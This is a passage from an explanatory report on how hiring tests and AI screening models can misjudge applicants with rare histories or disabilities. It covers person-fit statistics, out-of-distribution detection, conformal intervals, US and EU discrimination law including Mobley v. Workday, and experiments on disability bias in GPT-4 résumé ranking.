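adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = T² / (T² + SE²)

T is the standard deviation of true DIF across questions, and SE is the standard error of the estimate. If the average is zero and T is 0.5, the estimate of −1.63 becomes −0.65 with 100 dyslexic applicants and −0.14 with 10. The adjusted figures vary less from sample to sample and cause fewer false alarms because the method, like the ridge penalty, treats a small group as similar to everyone else. But if the question really halves the odds of a right answer for dyslexic people, an analyst with 10 dyslexic applicants will almost certainly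 miss it.

A larger sample doesn't help with a person who has no group, such as the nurse who became a programmer at fifty. Computer scientists have proposed a standard called individual fairness, under which similar people should get similar scores whatever their group. But, as Tay and colleagues point out, it defines similarity by the model's input data. If two answers were equally good but one was badly transcribed, they would count as dissimilar, and the standard would allow them different scores.

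One person can serve as their own match in a test of transcription. A firm can have someone type out a stuttering applicant's interview, then compare the model's score for that transcript with its score for the automatic one. Any difference comes from the speech recogniser, since the applicant, the answers and the scoring model are the same. The comparison needs no group, anchor items or job outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model would score a perfect transcript of that person correctly.

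## Can an untrustworthy individual score be recognised?

An applicant's own answers sometimes show that her score is untrustworthy. Cleary's test and DIF analysis cannot show this for an applicant who has no group, because both compare groups. Levine and Rubin (1976), in *Measuring the Appropriateness of Multiple-Choice Test Scores*, a report for ETS, considered students "so atypical and unlike other students" that an aptitude score does not properly measure their ability, and asked whether the pattern of answers could reveal this. In the journal version, Levine and Rubin (1979) tried several indicators on a simulation of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Their examples of atypical students included those who marked answers in the wrong rows and those who were exceptionally creative.

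Psychologists now use the term "person fit" for how well one person's answers agree with the model used to score them. Checking it requires a record of every answer and an estimate of each question's difficulty, but no group label. An employer who receives only the total score has to ask the test vendor to check person fit.

### How surprising are the answers?

The most widely studied person-fit statistic is l_z, the standardised log-likelihood. Suppose a test has five questions and, under the scoring model, people at a certain ability level have a 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 chance of answering them correctly. Two applicants at that level each get three right. For each applicant, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers they gave, right or wrong.

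| Chance of a right answer | First applicant | Logarithm | Second applicant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | −0.11 | wrong | −2.30 |
| 0.8 | right | −0.22 | wrong | −1.61 |
| 0.6 | right | −0.51 | right | −0.51 |
| 0.4 | wrong | −0.51 | right | −0.92 |
| 0.2 | wrong | −0.22 | right | −1.61 |
| Total | 3 right | −1.57 | 3 right | −6.95 |

The statistic compares this sum with what the model would expect:

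l_z = (sum − expected sum) / SD of the sum

expected sum = Σ [p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

variance of the sum = Σ p(1 − p) × [ln(p / (1 − p))]²

where p is the chance of a right answer. Here the expected sum is −2.67 and the SD is 1.06, so l_z is about +1.03 for the first applicant and −4.03 for the second. Their totals are identical.

Analysts usually treat l_z as if it followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. This is a poor approximation for such a short test. With these probabilities, nobody can get a value above +1.03, whereas 15% of a normal distribution lies above that point. If the distribution were normal, about 3 people in 100,000 would fall at or below −4.03, but among people whose answers follow the model, about 260 in 100,000 do.

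Even on longer tests, the analyst has to estimate ability from the same answers that l_z then checks. This makes odd answers look less surprising than they are, so l_z flags too few people. The statistician Tom Snijders developed a correction, which psychometricians are still studying in work such as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026). Errors in the scoring model can instead cause too many people to be flagged. In simulations, *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found that false alarms could become far too common at particular levels of ability, even when the overall rate looked better. Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The use of the l_z and l_z∗ person-fit statistics*, advise analysts to check whether the model fits the test before they judge whether a person fits the model.

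Simpler statistics do not need such a model. One of them counts the pairs of questions in which a person got the harder question right and the easier one wrong. The first applicant has no such pairs and the second has six, the most possible with three right answers out of five. Tendeiro and Meijer (2014) compared several simple statistics by simulation in *Detection of invalid test scores*, because guidelines for fair educational testing had begun to recommend person-fit checks without making clear which statistic to use.

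### What an odd pattern can mean

Cortina (1994), in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Test Appropriateness*, imagines a visually impaired person taking a test of English comprehension in which some questions are printed and an interviewer reads the others aloud. Most people find the two kinds about equally hard, but this person gets the spoken questions right and the printed ones wrong, however easy they are. This scattered pattern has a very low l_z. Cortina's more realistic examples are word problems given to people who read poorly, questions that assume knowledge of an unfamiliar culture, and extreme test anxiety. Carelessness and cheating can also produce odd patterns.

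These causes can distort scores in different directions even when l_z is the same. The second applicant in the table has an l_z of −4.03. Suppose she used a screen reader that garbled the two easiest questions. Then only her answers to the three hardest questions are trustworthy, and since she got all three right, her total is too low. If she had instead bought the answers to those three, only her answers to the two easiest would be trustworthy, and since she got both wrong, her total would be far too high.

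A total score may be about right even when the pattern of answers is odd. Someone who went to school in another country, for example, might have learned topics in a different order, and so miss some questions that local applicants find easy while getting some hard ones right.

Much of the early interest in person fit concerned cheating. The American armed forces, for example, were paying bonuses to recruits who scored high enough on enlistment tests, which gave recruits a reason to cheat. An employer who thinks about person fit in the same way may treat every flag as a sign of dishonesty, which would be a serious mistake with a disabled applicant.

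Flags are also often false alarms. According to Cortina, researchers commonly treat an l_z below −1.65 as aberrant, which on a normal distribution means flagging 5% of people who answer as the model expects. If 30 of 1,000 applicants have badly distorted scores and l_z detects half of them, it will flag those 15 and about 49 others. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the distorted scores. The data also limit what any statistic can detect. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* calculated the highest detection rates possible from the answers alone and found them only moderately high for a long test. At low false-alarm rates, one version of l_z detected about 65% as much cheating as the best possible method.

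### Do odd patterns go with poor predictions?

If a low l_z identifies untrustworthy scores, those scores should predict job performance less well than others do. Schmitt, Cortina and Whitney (1993), in *Appropriateness fit and criterion-related validity*, examined this in a concurrent study, where employees may not try very hard on the test. They removed people whose answers did not match their ability levels and recalculated the correlation between test scores and performance. Removing people based on l_z barely changed the correlation, but an index that combines misfit across several tests was more promising.

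A few bad scores hardly affect a correlation, so we would expect only a small change in validity. Meijer (1997), in *Person fit and criterion-related validity*, used simulated data to find out how many bad scores it takes to lower validity. Validity dropped substantially when at least 15% of the sample guessed every answer, a severe form of misfit, and scores correlated 0.3 or 0.4 with the criterion. Using l_z to remove the misfitting people raised validity by 0.03 at most.

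Meijer's other results are more relevant to individual applicants. Meijer found that l_z could identify groups of people whose scores correlated weakly with the criterion, but adding it to the regression improved predictions only when 30% of the simulated people had misfitting answers. An employer could therefore use l_z as a reason to doubt a score, but could seldom use it to calculate a better one.

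Schmitt and Chan (1999), in *Correlates of Person Fit and Effect of Person Fit on Test Validity*, found a clearer effect with real cognitive and personality tests. The validity of the cognitive tests fell as l_z rose. On the usual scale, this would mean that scores were less valid for people who fitted the model better, so the study probably reversed the sign, with high values indicating misfit. If so, its results support using person fit as a warning about individual scores.

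The same study found no correlation between people's l_z values on tests of different abilities, and almost none between cognitive and personality tests. Misfit on an ability test therefore seems to depend on the particular combination of person and test, which agrees with Rodriguez and Thurlow's view that difficulties arise from interactions between the two. An employer can't assume that an applicant who shows no misfit on one test will show none on the next.

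Misfit also matters more when places are scarce. *The effect of item and person misfit on selection decisions* (2015), a report for the American Law School Admission Council, removed misfitting questions and answer patterns from two real datasets and compared the rankings before and after. Misfit had a more serious effect when the selection rate was small to moderate, and an unimportant one when it was larger. Employers with hundreds of applications per job usually have low selection rates.

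### Warning signs for screening models

A résumé has no right answers or questions of known difficulty, so l_z can't be calculated for it. Computer scientists instead try to detect inputs that are out-of-distribution. The simplest way is to measure how far an applicant is from the training data. For two inputs, a and b, measured in SDs from their averages and correlated r with each other, a standard measure is

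squared distance = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Suppose years since leaving school and years of programming are jointly normally distributed among a firm's programmers, with a correlation of 0.8. A veteran who is 1.5 SDs above average on both has a squared distance of 2.5, and 29% of the staff are at least that far out. The former nurse who became a programmer at fifty is 1.5 SDs above average on years since leaving school and 1.5 below on years of programming. Neither figure is unusual on its own, but her squared distance is 22.5, and about one programmer in 77,000 would be at least that far out.

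To calculate this, the firm needs the training data, or at least their averages and correlations. It must also choose the inputs carefully. With 100 unrelated inputs, the average squared distance is 100, with an SD of 14. Someone who is 4 SDs from the average on one input and ordinary on the rest has a squared distance of about 115, which is unremarkable. If the model's score depends heavily on that one input, the measure will miss an applicant whose score is mostly guesswork. It can also flag an applicant who is unusual only on inputs that hardly affect the score.

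Density estimation measures how common an applicant's combination of inputs is, without assuming that the data form a single cluster around an average. This helps when a firm employs two different kinds of people and an applicant falls between them. But it needs far more data. If an analyst divides each of six inputs into ten bands, there are a million possible combinations, and nearly all of them will be empty in a staff file of 2,000. The analyst then has to make assumptions about how density changes between the occupied ones. For a language model, perplexity is a similar measure.

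A third approach is to train several models, for instance on different random samples of the staff file, and see how much their scores for an applicant differ. The firm must be able to retrain the model, but it doesn't have to define distance. However, similar models can agree even where the firm has no evidence. Decision trees, for example, would all treat the woman with the three-year gap like someone with the longest gap on file, so their scores for her could be close together. Adding a different kind of model would help, since the firm's linear formula scored her much lower.

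An employer who uses someone else's language model can rarely apply these methods to it directly, because the employer has no access to the training text or the model's internal calculations. The employer can have the model rate the same résumé twenty times, but similar ratings show only that the model is consistent, and it could consistently underrate applicants from a college that rarely appears in its training text.

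### Intervals that are right 90% of the time

Conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction, using the errors a model made on people it was not trained on. Suppose a firm keeps 199 employees out of training, predicts their performance ratings and ranks the errors by size, ignoring direction. The 180th smallest is 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The firm then extends every new prediction by 0.85 in each direction, so an applicant with a predicted rating of 3.4 gets a range of 2.55 to 4.25.

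If the new person comes from the same population as the 199, her error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 180 smallest, in which case her actual rating lies inside the range. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but a bad model will have wide ranges.

But the guarantee is an average over everyone, and coverage for a rare subgroup can be far lower. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with an SD of 0.5 for 98% of people and 1.5 for the other 2%. A margin of 0.85 covers 91% of the first group and only 43% of the second, yet overall coverage is still 90%. Even if the ranges were wrong for every member of the rare group, the firm could reach 90% overall by covering 92% of everyone else.

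One remedy is to calculate a separate margin for each group. This requires a group label and at least nine held-out members with known outcomes, since with fewer, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage. With two members, using the larger of their errors as the margin guarantees only 67%. Another remedy is to give wider ranges to people who are further from the training data, which works to the extent that distance predicts the size of the errors. Statisticians have proved that, without assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of person, however rare, and still give usefully narrow ranges.

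Hiring adds another problem. The firm has outcomes only for people it selected, so the 199 people are all employees, while the new person is an applicant. The argument that her error could take any of the 200 places therefore no longer holds. The range for the woman with the three-year gap would be exactly as wide as everyone else's, and the firm would have no outcomes for people like her from which to learn that it should be wider.

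### Who gets flagged

A detector that looks for people far from the average tends to flag members of small groups. Suppose 5% of staff went to school abroad, and on one input they average 1.5 SDs higher than the others, where the SD is measured within each group and is the same for both. The overall average is then close to the majority's. If the detector flags everyone more than 2 of these SDs from the overall average, it flags 5% of the majority and 28% of those educated abroad. If the two groups were the same size, it would flag 11% of each.

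This may be justified if the model has seen few people educated abroad, because its scores for them may well be less reliable, and flagging them at the majority's rate would leave many doubtful scores unnoticed. But if the input has little effect on the score, the detector is flagging people just for being educated abroad. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know how often flagged and unflagged scores turn out wrong in each group, which again requires data on outcomes. Whether a higher rate of flags harms a group also depends on how the employer responds to a flag, which could be with a careful human review or a rejection.

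Person-fit statistics can also differ between groups. Schmitt and Chan found higher average l_z values for Black than for White test takers, and for men than for women. If high values mean misfit in that study, a fixed cut-off would probably flag Black applicants and men more often. Differences in conscientiousness partly explained the gap between men and women, but neither conscientiousness nor motivation explained the racial gap. The tests may have contained questions that worked differently for Black test takers, in which case the flags would result from DIF.

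Flags can also change the data that future scores depend on. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes removing people with odd answer patterns as a common way to stop them from distorting estimates of the questions' properties. This is sensible if they answered at random. But if they answered oddly because of a disability, removing them makes the scoring model depend even more on everyone else's answers, so the next applicant with that disability will look stranger. An alternative in the same literature keeps such people in the data but gives them less weight.

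### Misjudged without looking unusual

All these methods detect inconsistency or rarity, but a score can be wrong without either. Cortina distinguishes influences that affect some questions more than others from those that affect a person's answers throughout. The second kind does not make the answers inconsistent, so l_z should not detect it.

Suppose one applicant finds every question on the five-question test hard to read, and she gets only the easiest one right instead of the three easiest. The scoring model assigns her a lower ability and lowers its estimates of her chances of answering each question correctly to about 0.48, 0.29, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03. Her answers fit those estimates, and her l_z is about +0.6. The visually impaired person in Cortina's example would also be harder to detect if every question were on paper.

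A barrier that affects only a few questions can go unnoticed too. For example, a dyslexic applicant might take a 40-question test with eight questions at each of the five original levels of difficulty. She can't finish reading four of the questions, one at each level except the hardest, and gets them wrong. This lowers her score by 2.7 marks on average, which could easily put her below a cut-off, but her average l_z is only about −0.8. Fewer than one in five applicants in her position would have an l_z below −1.65.

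Cortina's own data suggest the same. In a sample of 165 statistics students, carelessness and anxiety about mathematics were significantly related to scores on a 75-question test, but neither was significantly related to l_z. Anxious students may have known less statistics, and a larger sample might have revealed weak effects. Still, the study provides no evidence that l_z would have identified the students whose scores were lowered by carelessness or anxiety.

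Detectors for screening models have the same limitation, because they can use only the inputs. If reading difficulties lower an applicant's questionnaire result by a full SD, her inputs may look just like those of a hundred employees who read the questions easily but had less of the skill. Her inputs are then close to the training data, several models' predictions for her will probably agree, and her conformal range looks as reliable as theirs.

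## What do legal tests of disparity catch and miss?

American discrimination law tests screening models by comparing the pass rates of different groups of applicants, which does not require looking inside the model. Lawyers call a substantially lower pass rate for one group adverse impact, or disparate impact, and it can make an employer liable even if nobody meant to discriminate. Because the test uses only pass rates, it can catch faults that do not show up in one person's answers, such as a questionnaire that is equally hard to read throughout. But it misses faults that do not lower the pass rate of any group being counted.

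### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. In 1978, the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to hold the government to the same principles as other employers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The Guidelines compare groups by the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

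Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.8. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the applicants atypical.

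The usual significance test is

z = difference in selection rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate for both groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If both groups really had the same chance, z would be further than about 2 from zero only 5% of the time. Courts have often looked for a gap of two or three standard deviations, a yardstick the Supreme Court used in two cases in 1977.

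The ratio and the significance test can give conflicting results. If a large employer passes 60% of 10,000 men and 58% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.97 but z is 2.9. The ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone passes or fails. Pass rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, although the model rejects the second group four times as often. Pass rates of 2% and 1.5% give a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

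In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) dispute the common belief that the four-fifths rule defines discrimination. They consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. Courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive.

### Three selected out of eight

Suppose a model passes 580 of 1,000 applicants from the largest group and 3 of 8 from a small one. The selection rates are 58% and 37.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold. But the z-score for the difference in rates is only about 1.2, and passing one more person from the small group would have raised the ratio to 0.86.

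| Selected from the group of 8 | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.9 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.2 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.5 | no | no |

An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, showed that the rule can often indicate adverse impact where there is none and miss it where it exists. Both errors are frequent when the small group has eight applicants. If their true chance of passing were 58%, the same as everyone else's, three or fewer would pass about 21% of the time, and the rule would raise a false alarm. If their true chance were only 40%, four or more would still pass about 41% of the time, and the rule would miss the disparity. The significance test is much less prone to false alarms, but it would detect that lower chance only 11% of the time.

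Under the Guidelines, an agency has a partial remedy when numbers are too small to be reliable. It may consider results from a longer period, or from other places that use the same procedure in the same way. Three years of identical results, with 9 of 24 selected from the small group and 1,740 of 3,000 from the large one, would bring z to 2.0. This works for a paper test that stays the same, but if the firm retrains its model every few months, several different models will have scored the 24 people.

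### When the employer has to justify the model

A plaintiff must show a disparity and trace it to a specific selection procedure, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact.

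The Guidelines let an employer show that a procedure is job-related by correlating its scores with job performance, by showing that it is a fair sample of the work, or by showing that it measures a trait the job requires. The correlation does little to protect unusual applicants, because a score that does not predict performance for 3% of people has almost the same validity coefficient as one that works for everyone, and would be about as good a defense in court.

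Under the Guidelines, employers should study whether a selection procedure is unfair to a group where this is technically feasible. The Guidelines define a procedure as unfair if a group's lower scores do not correspond to lower job performance, which is close to Cleary's definition of bias. But such a study is feasible only if the employer has enough employees from the group.

The Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* gives individuals somewhat more protection. Connecticut had used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to balance the final figures. The Court held that the balanced result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals, not only groups. An employer therefore can't make up for a biased résumé screen by favouring the disadvantaged group at the interview. Even so, the plaintiffs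 had to begin their case with their group's pass rate.

### Who drops out of the count

New York City requires impact ratios for some screening models. Under Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but an audit by the state comptroller in December 2025 found serious weaknesses in the city's enforcement.

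The city's rules let the auditor omit a group from the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The eight applicants in the example are 0.8% of 1,008, so the ratio of 0.65 might not appear. The auditor must still publish their number and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. The Guidelines' record-keeping section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), instead covers racial and national-origin groups that make up more than 2% of the local labour force. A group that is common in the area but rare among a firm's applicants would still be covered.

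Applicants who do not state their race are also left out of the audit. Suppose a model passes 360 of 600 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If 30 of the Black applicants leave the question blank, and the model passes only 5 of those 30, the audit counts 35 passes out of 70. The ratio rises to 0.83, above four-fifths, although the model has not changed. A New York audit must report how many people it left out for this reason, but readers cannot tell from that count alone whether including them would raise or lower the ratio.

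Local Law 144 does not require ratios for disability or age. Employers would usually lack the data to calculate one for disability, because federal law generally bars questions about disability before a job offer. A single ratio for all disabled applicants could also mislead, because it might look normal even if a model passed every blind applicant and rejected every applicant who stutters.

Many unusual people are counted in disparity tests but have little effect on the result. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the logistics firm, and 20 of the women and 10 of the men have long career gaps. The model rejects all 30 and passes 58% of everyone else. About 56% of the women and 57% of the men pass, for an impact ratio of 0.98. The model would pass an audit despite rejecting everyone with a long gap, because those rejections are spread over two large groups. Pooling results over many jobs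 can also hide disparities. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research on a tool that could pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

### Disability law and the individual applicant

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". One person who lost an opportunity because of a disability can have a claim, whatever the selection rate of any group. As under Title VII, the employer can defend a criterion as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

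Another provision of the ADA requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skills a test is meant to measure, not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. In psychometric terms, this prohibits one kind of construct-irrelevant variance. Employers can use a typing test to measure typing speed, but a reasoning test that requires fast typing may violate the Act when an applicant with a hand impairment takes it.

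The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* applies these provisions to software. One of its examples is a tool that compares applicants with an employer's current successful employees. The tool may discriminate against disabled applicants because employers have historically excluded disabled people from many jobs, so there may be none among those employees. In another example, a county government analyses applicants' faces and voices, which may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. The department also warns that a transport agency whose tool works for blind applicants can still break the law if the tool discriminates against applicants with another disability, such as epilepsy.

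The EEOC's 2022 guidance on the ADA and hiring software describes a case much like that of the woman with the three-year gap, in which a chatbot rejects everyone who mentions a significant gap in employment. If an applicant stopped working for medical treatment, the chatbot may have screened her out because of a disability. The guidance adds that this can happen to a person no matter how well other disabled people do on the same assessment.

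To win such a case, the woman would have to show that her illness counts as a disability, or left her with a record of one, and that she can do the job. The logistics firm would then have to justify its use of the gap, which could be difficult. Nobody in its records had a gap longer than a few months, so it has no evidence that a three-year gap predicts poor performance. The lack of similar people, which is a problem for the applicant under the four-fifths rule, therefore helps her under the ADA.

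But she first has to find out that the firm's software marked her "not recommended", and she may know only that she didn't get an interview. Applicants also have to request accommodations, such as extra time or a different format, and they can't tell which ones they need without knowing how the firm will test them. The Department of Justice suggests that employers may need to tell applicants what technology they use and how it evaluates people.

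The ADA also protects only people with disabilities. The nurse who became a programmer at fifty can invoke the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which covers workers aged 40 and over. But if she relies on disparate impact, she must show that the model harms older applicants as a group. No federal statute protects a person simply because few others have a similar history.

The Department of Justice's guidance was still online in mid-2026, but it is not legally binding and the department can withdraw it at any time. It refers readers to the EEOC's 2022 guidance for more detail, which the EEOC removed from its website in January 2025 along with *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on AI tools and adverse impact under Title VII. The removals did not change what the statutes require.

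### What changed in Washington

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC has since adopted an enforcement plan that favours cases of intentional discrimination. The employment law firm Seyfarth reports in its update *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) that the commission intends to rely on disparate impact as little as possible.

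The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its July 2026 agenda split this into two rules, one of which would withdraw the Guidelines' interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule and the advice on proving that a test is job-related. The agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the rescission to the White House for review. Under the agenda entry, the change would apply only to the EEOC, and other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* shows that the Labor Department's copy was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

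None of this repeals disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Applicants and state agencies can still sue, and an employer must justify a procedure that causes a disparity. According to the National Law Review, withdrawing the Guidelines would take away the employer's accepted method of justifying such a procedure, but courts might go on using the same principles.

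The second rule, which was only a proposal in July, may matter more for small groups. It would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer who discards those records can't combine three years of results to check whether 3 out of 8 was bad luck.

Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. The EEOC had used these data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The data covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not show whom a screening model rejected.

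Some states are moving the other way. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of these laws is a case against Workday, whose recruiting software thousands of organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and being rejected for all of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. That timing suggests automation, but the rejection could have come from a simple rule set by the employer rather than a learned model.

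In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for northern California held that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. She allowed the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley alleges that personality tests on the platform tend to screen out people with depression and anxiety.

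In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. She reasoned in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the central question, whether the software has a disparate impact on people over 40, has the same answer for all of them. A person with a rare history can't easily bring a case this way, because few others share the question. The order also describes Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". An unfamiliar résumé could plausibly be marked "unable to score", and the outcome would then depend on how the employer treats that label.

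Workday argued that the ADEA does not cover job applicants. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reported that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

The claim closest to the situation of the woman with the three-year gap comes from another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. She alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and reject people because of them. Sellers lists employment gaps among these signs. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin let the claim go ahead on June 22, 2026, on the narrow ground that the new allegations were within the permission she had given to amend the complaint. She has not decided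 whether Workday's tools do what Hughes alleges. In the same ruling, she allowed claims under California law and dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools use only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That would not answer Hughes's claim, because a model with no information about applicants' health can still lower the scores of people who have been ill if it treats continuous employment as a qualification.

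On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people, according to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, and that each employer decides whether to switch the features on and whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and without them nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

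Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. By the plaintiffs' account, employers on the platform made about 27 million offers for 356 million applications in 2024, or one for every 13. Most applications would fail with or without a score, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed among ordinary rejections. For the same reason, a rejection is weak evidence against Workday. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

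### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates screening models whether or not anyone has proved harm. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers who use such a system must tell applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

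European data protection law already gives individuals a related right. With some exceptions, a company may not make a decision that significantly affects a person by automated means alone. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The right applies to each applicant separately, however rare her history, but it protects her less if a recruiter formally makes the decision and almost always follows the model's recommendation.

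The AI Act's rules on data again rely on groups. Training data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the developer intends the system to be used on. That could require a vendor to add records from a neglected minority, but it would do little for an applicant with a very rare combination of features. Canada's accessibility standard states this limit explicitly.

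## What happens when unusual applicants are put through screening tools?

Researchers who can't see inside a screening tool can still test it with invented applications. They write a résumé, change one fact and compare the two scores. For example, the logistics firm's formula would give the delivery coordinator's application 0.30 with her three-year gap and 0.66 without it.

The difference would show that the gap lowers her score, but not which score is more accurate, because that depends on how well she would do the job. Most experiments on unusual applicants have this limitation. An exception is a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill, which measured how well the people a model selected did their jobs.

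### Résumés that mention a disability

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) reports an early experiment on language models. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues took the CV of a real graduate student in computer science and made a second version that added a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel talk and membership of a student organisation, each mentioning a disability. They asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to rank the two versions for a research job at a software company, ten times for each of six descriptions of disability. They also tried a customised GPT-4 with written instructions to value inclusion and disability justice.

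| Disability mentioned | Longer CV ranked first, GPT-4 | Longer CV ranked first, customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", no type given | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

If GPT-4 had chosen at random, it would have ranked the longer CV first 15 times or fewer in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 such experiments. The differences between disabilities are less certain, because a fair coin tossed ten times would give two or fewer heads about one time in 18.

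This is stronger evidence than most label experiments provide, because the longer CV contained everything in the shorter one and more. It is hard to think of a job-related reason to rank it lower. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did not mark the CV down for extra awards unrelated to disability. GPT-4's explanations often described the candidate with the longer CV as having a narrower research focus, although the two CVs listed the same research. (A model's explanation may not reveal what actually produced its ranking.)

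Still, the experiment had no criterion measure, and it tested only one CV, for one job, on one model that has long since been replaced by newer ones. The sixty repetitions show how GPT-4 treated that CV but provide little evidence of how it would treat a cashier's.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked GPT-4o-mini and four small open models to pick one of three candidates for each of 16 occupations. The models received no résumés. They were told that the candidates had similar qualifications, and all three had the same name, gender and race. The candidates differed only in their answer to a question about disability: "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer". All five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no". Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who answered "yes",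 while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

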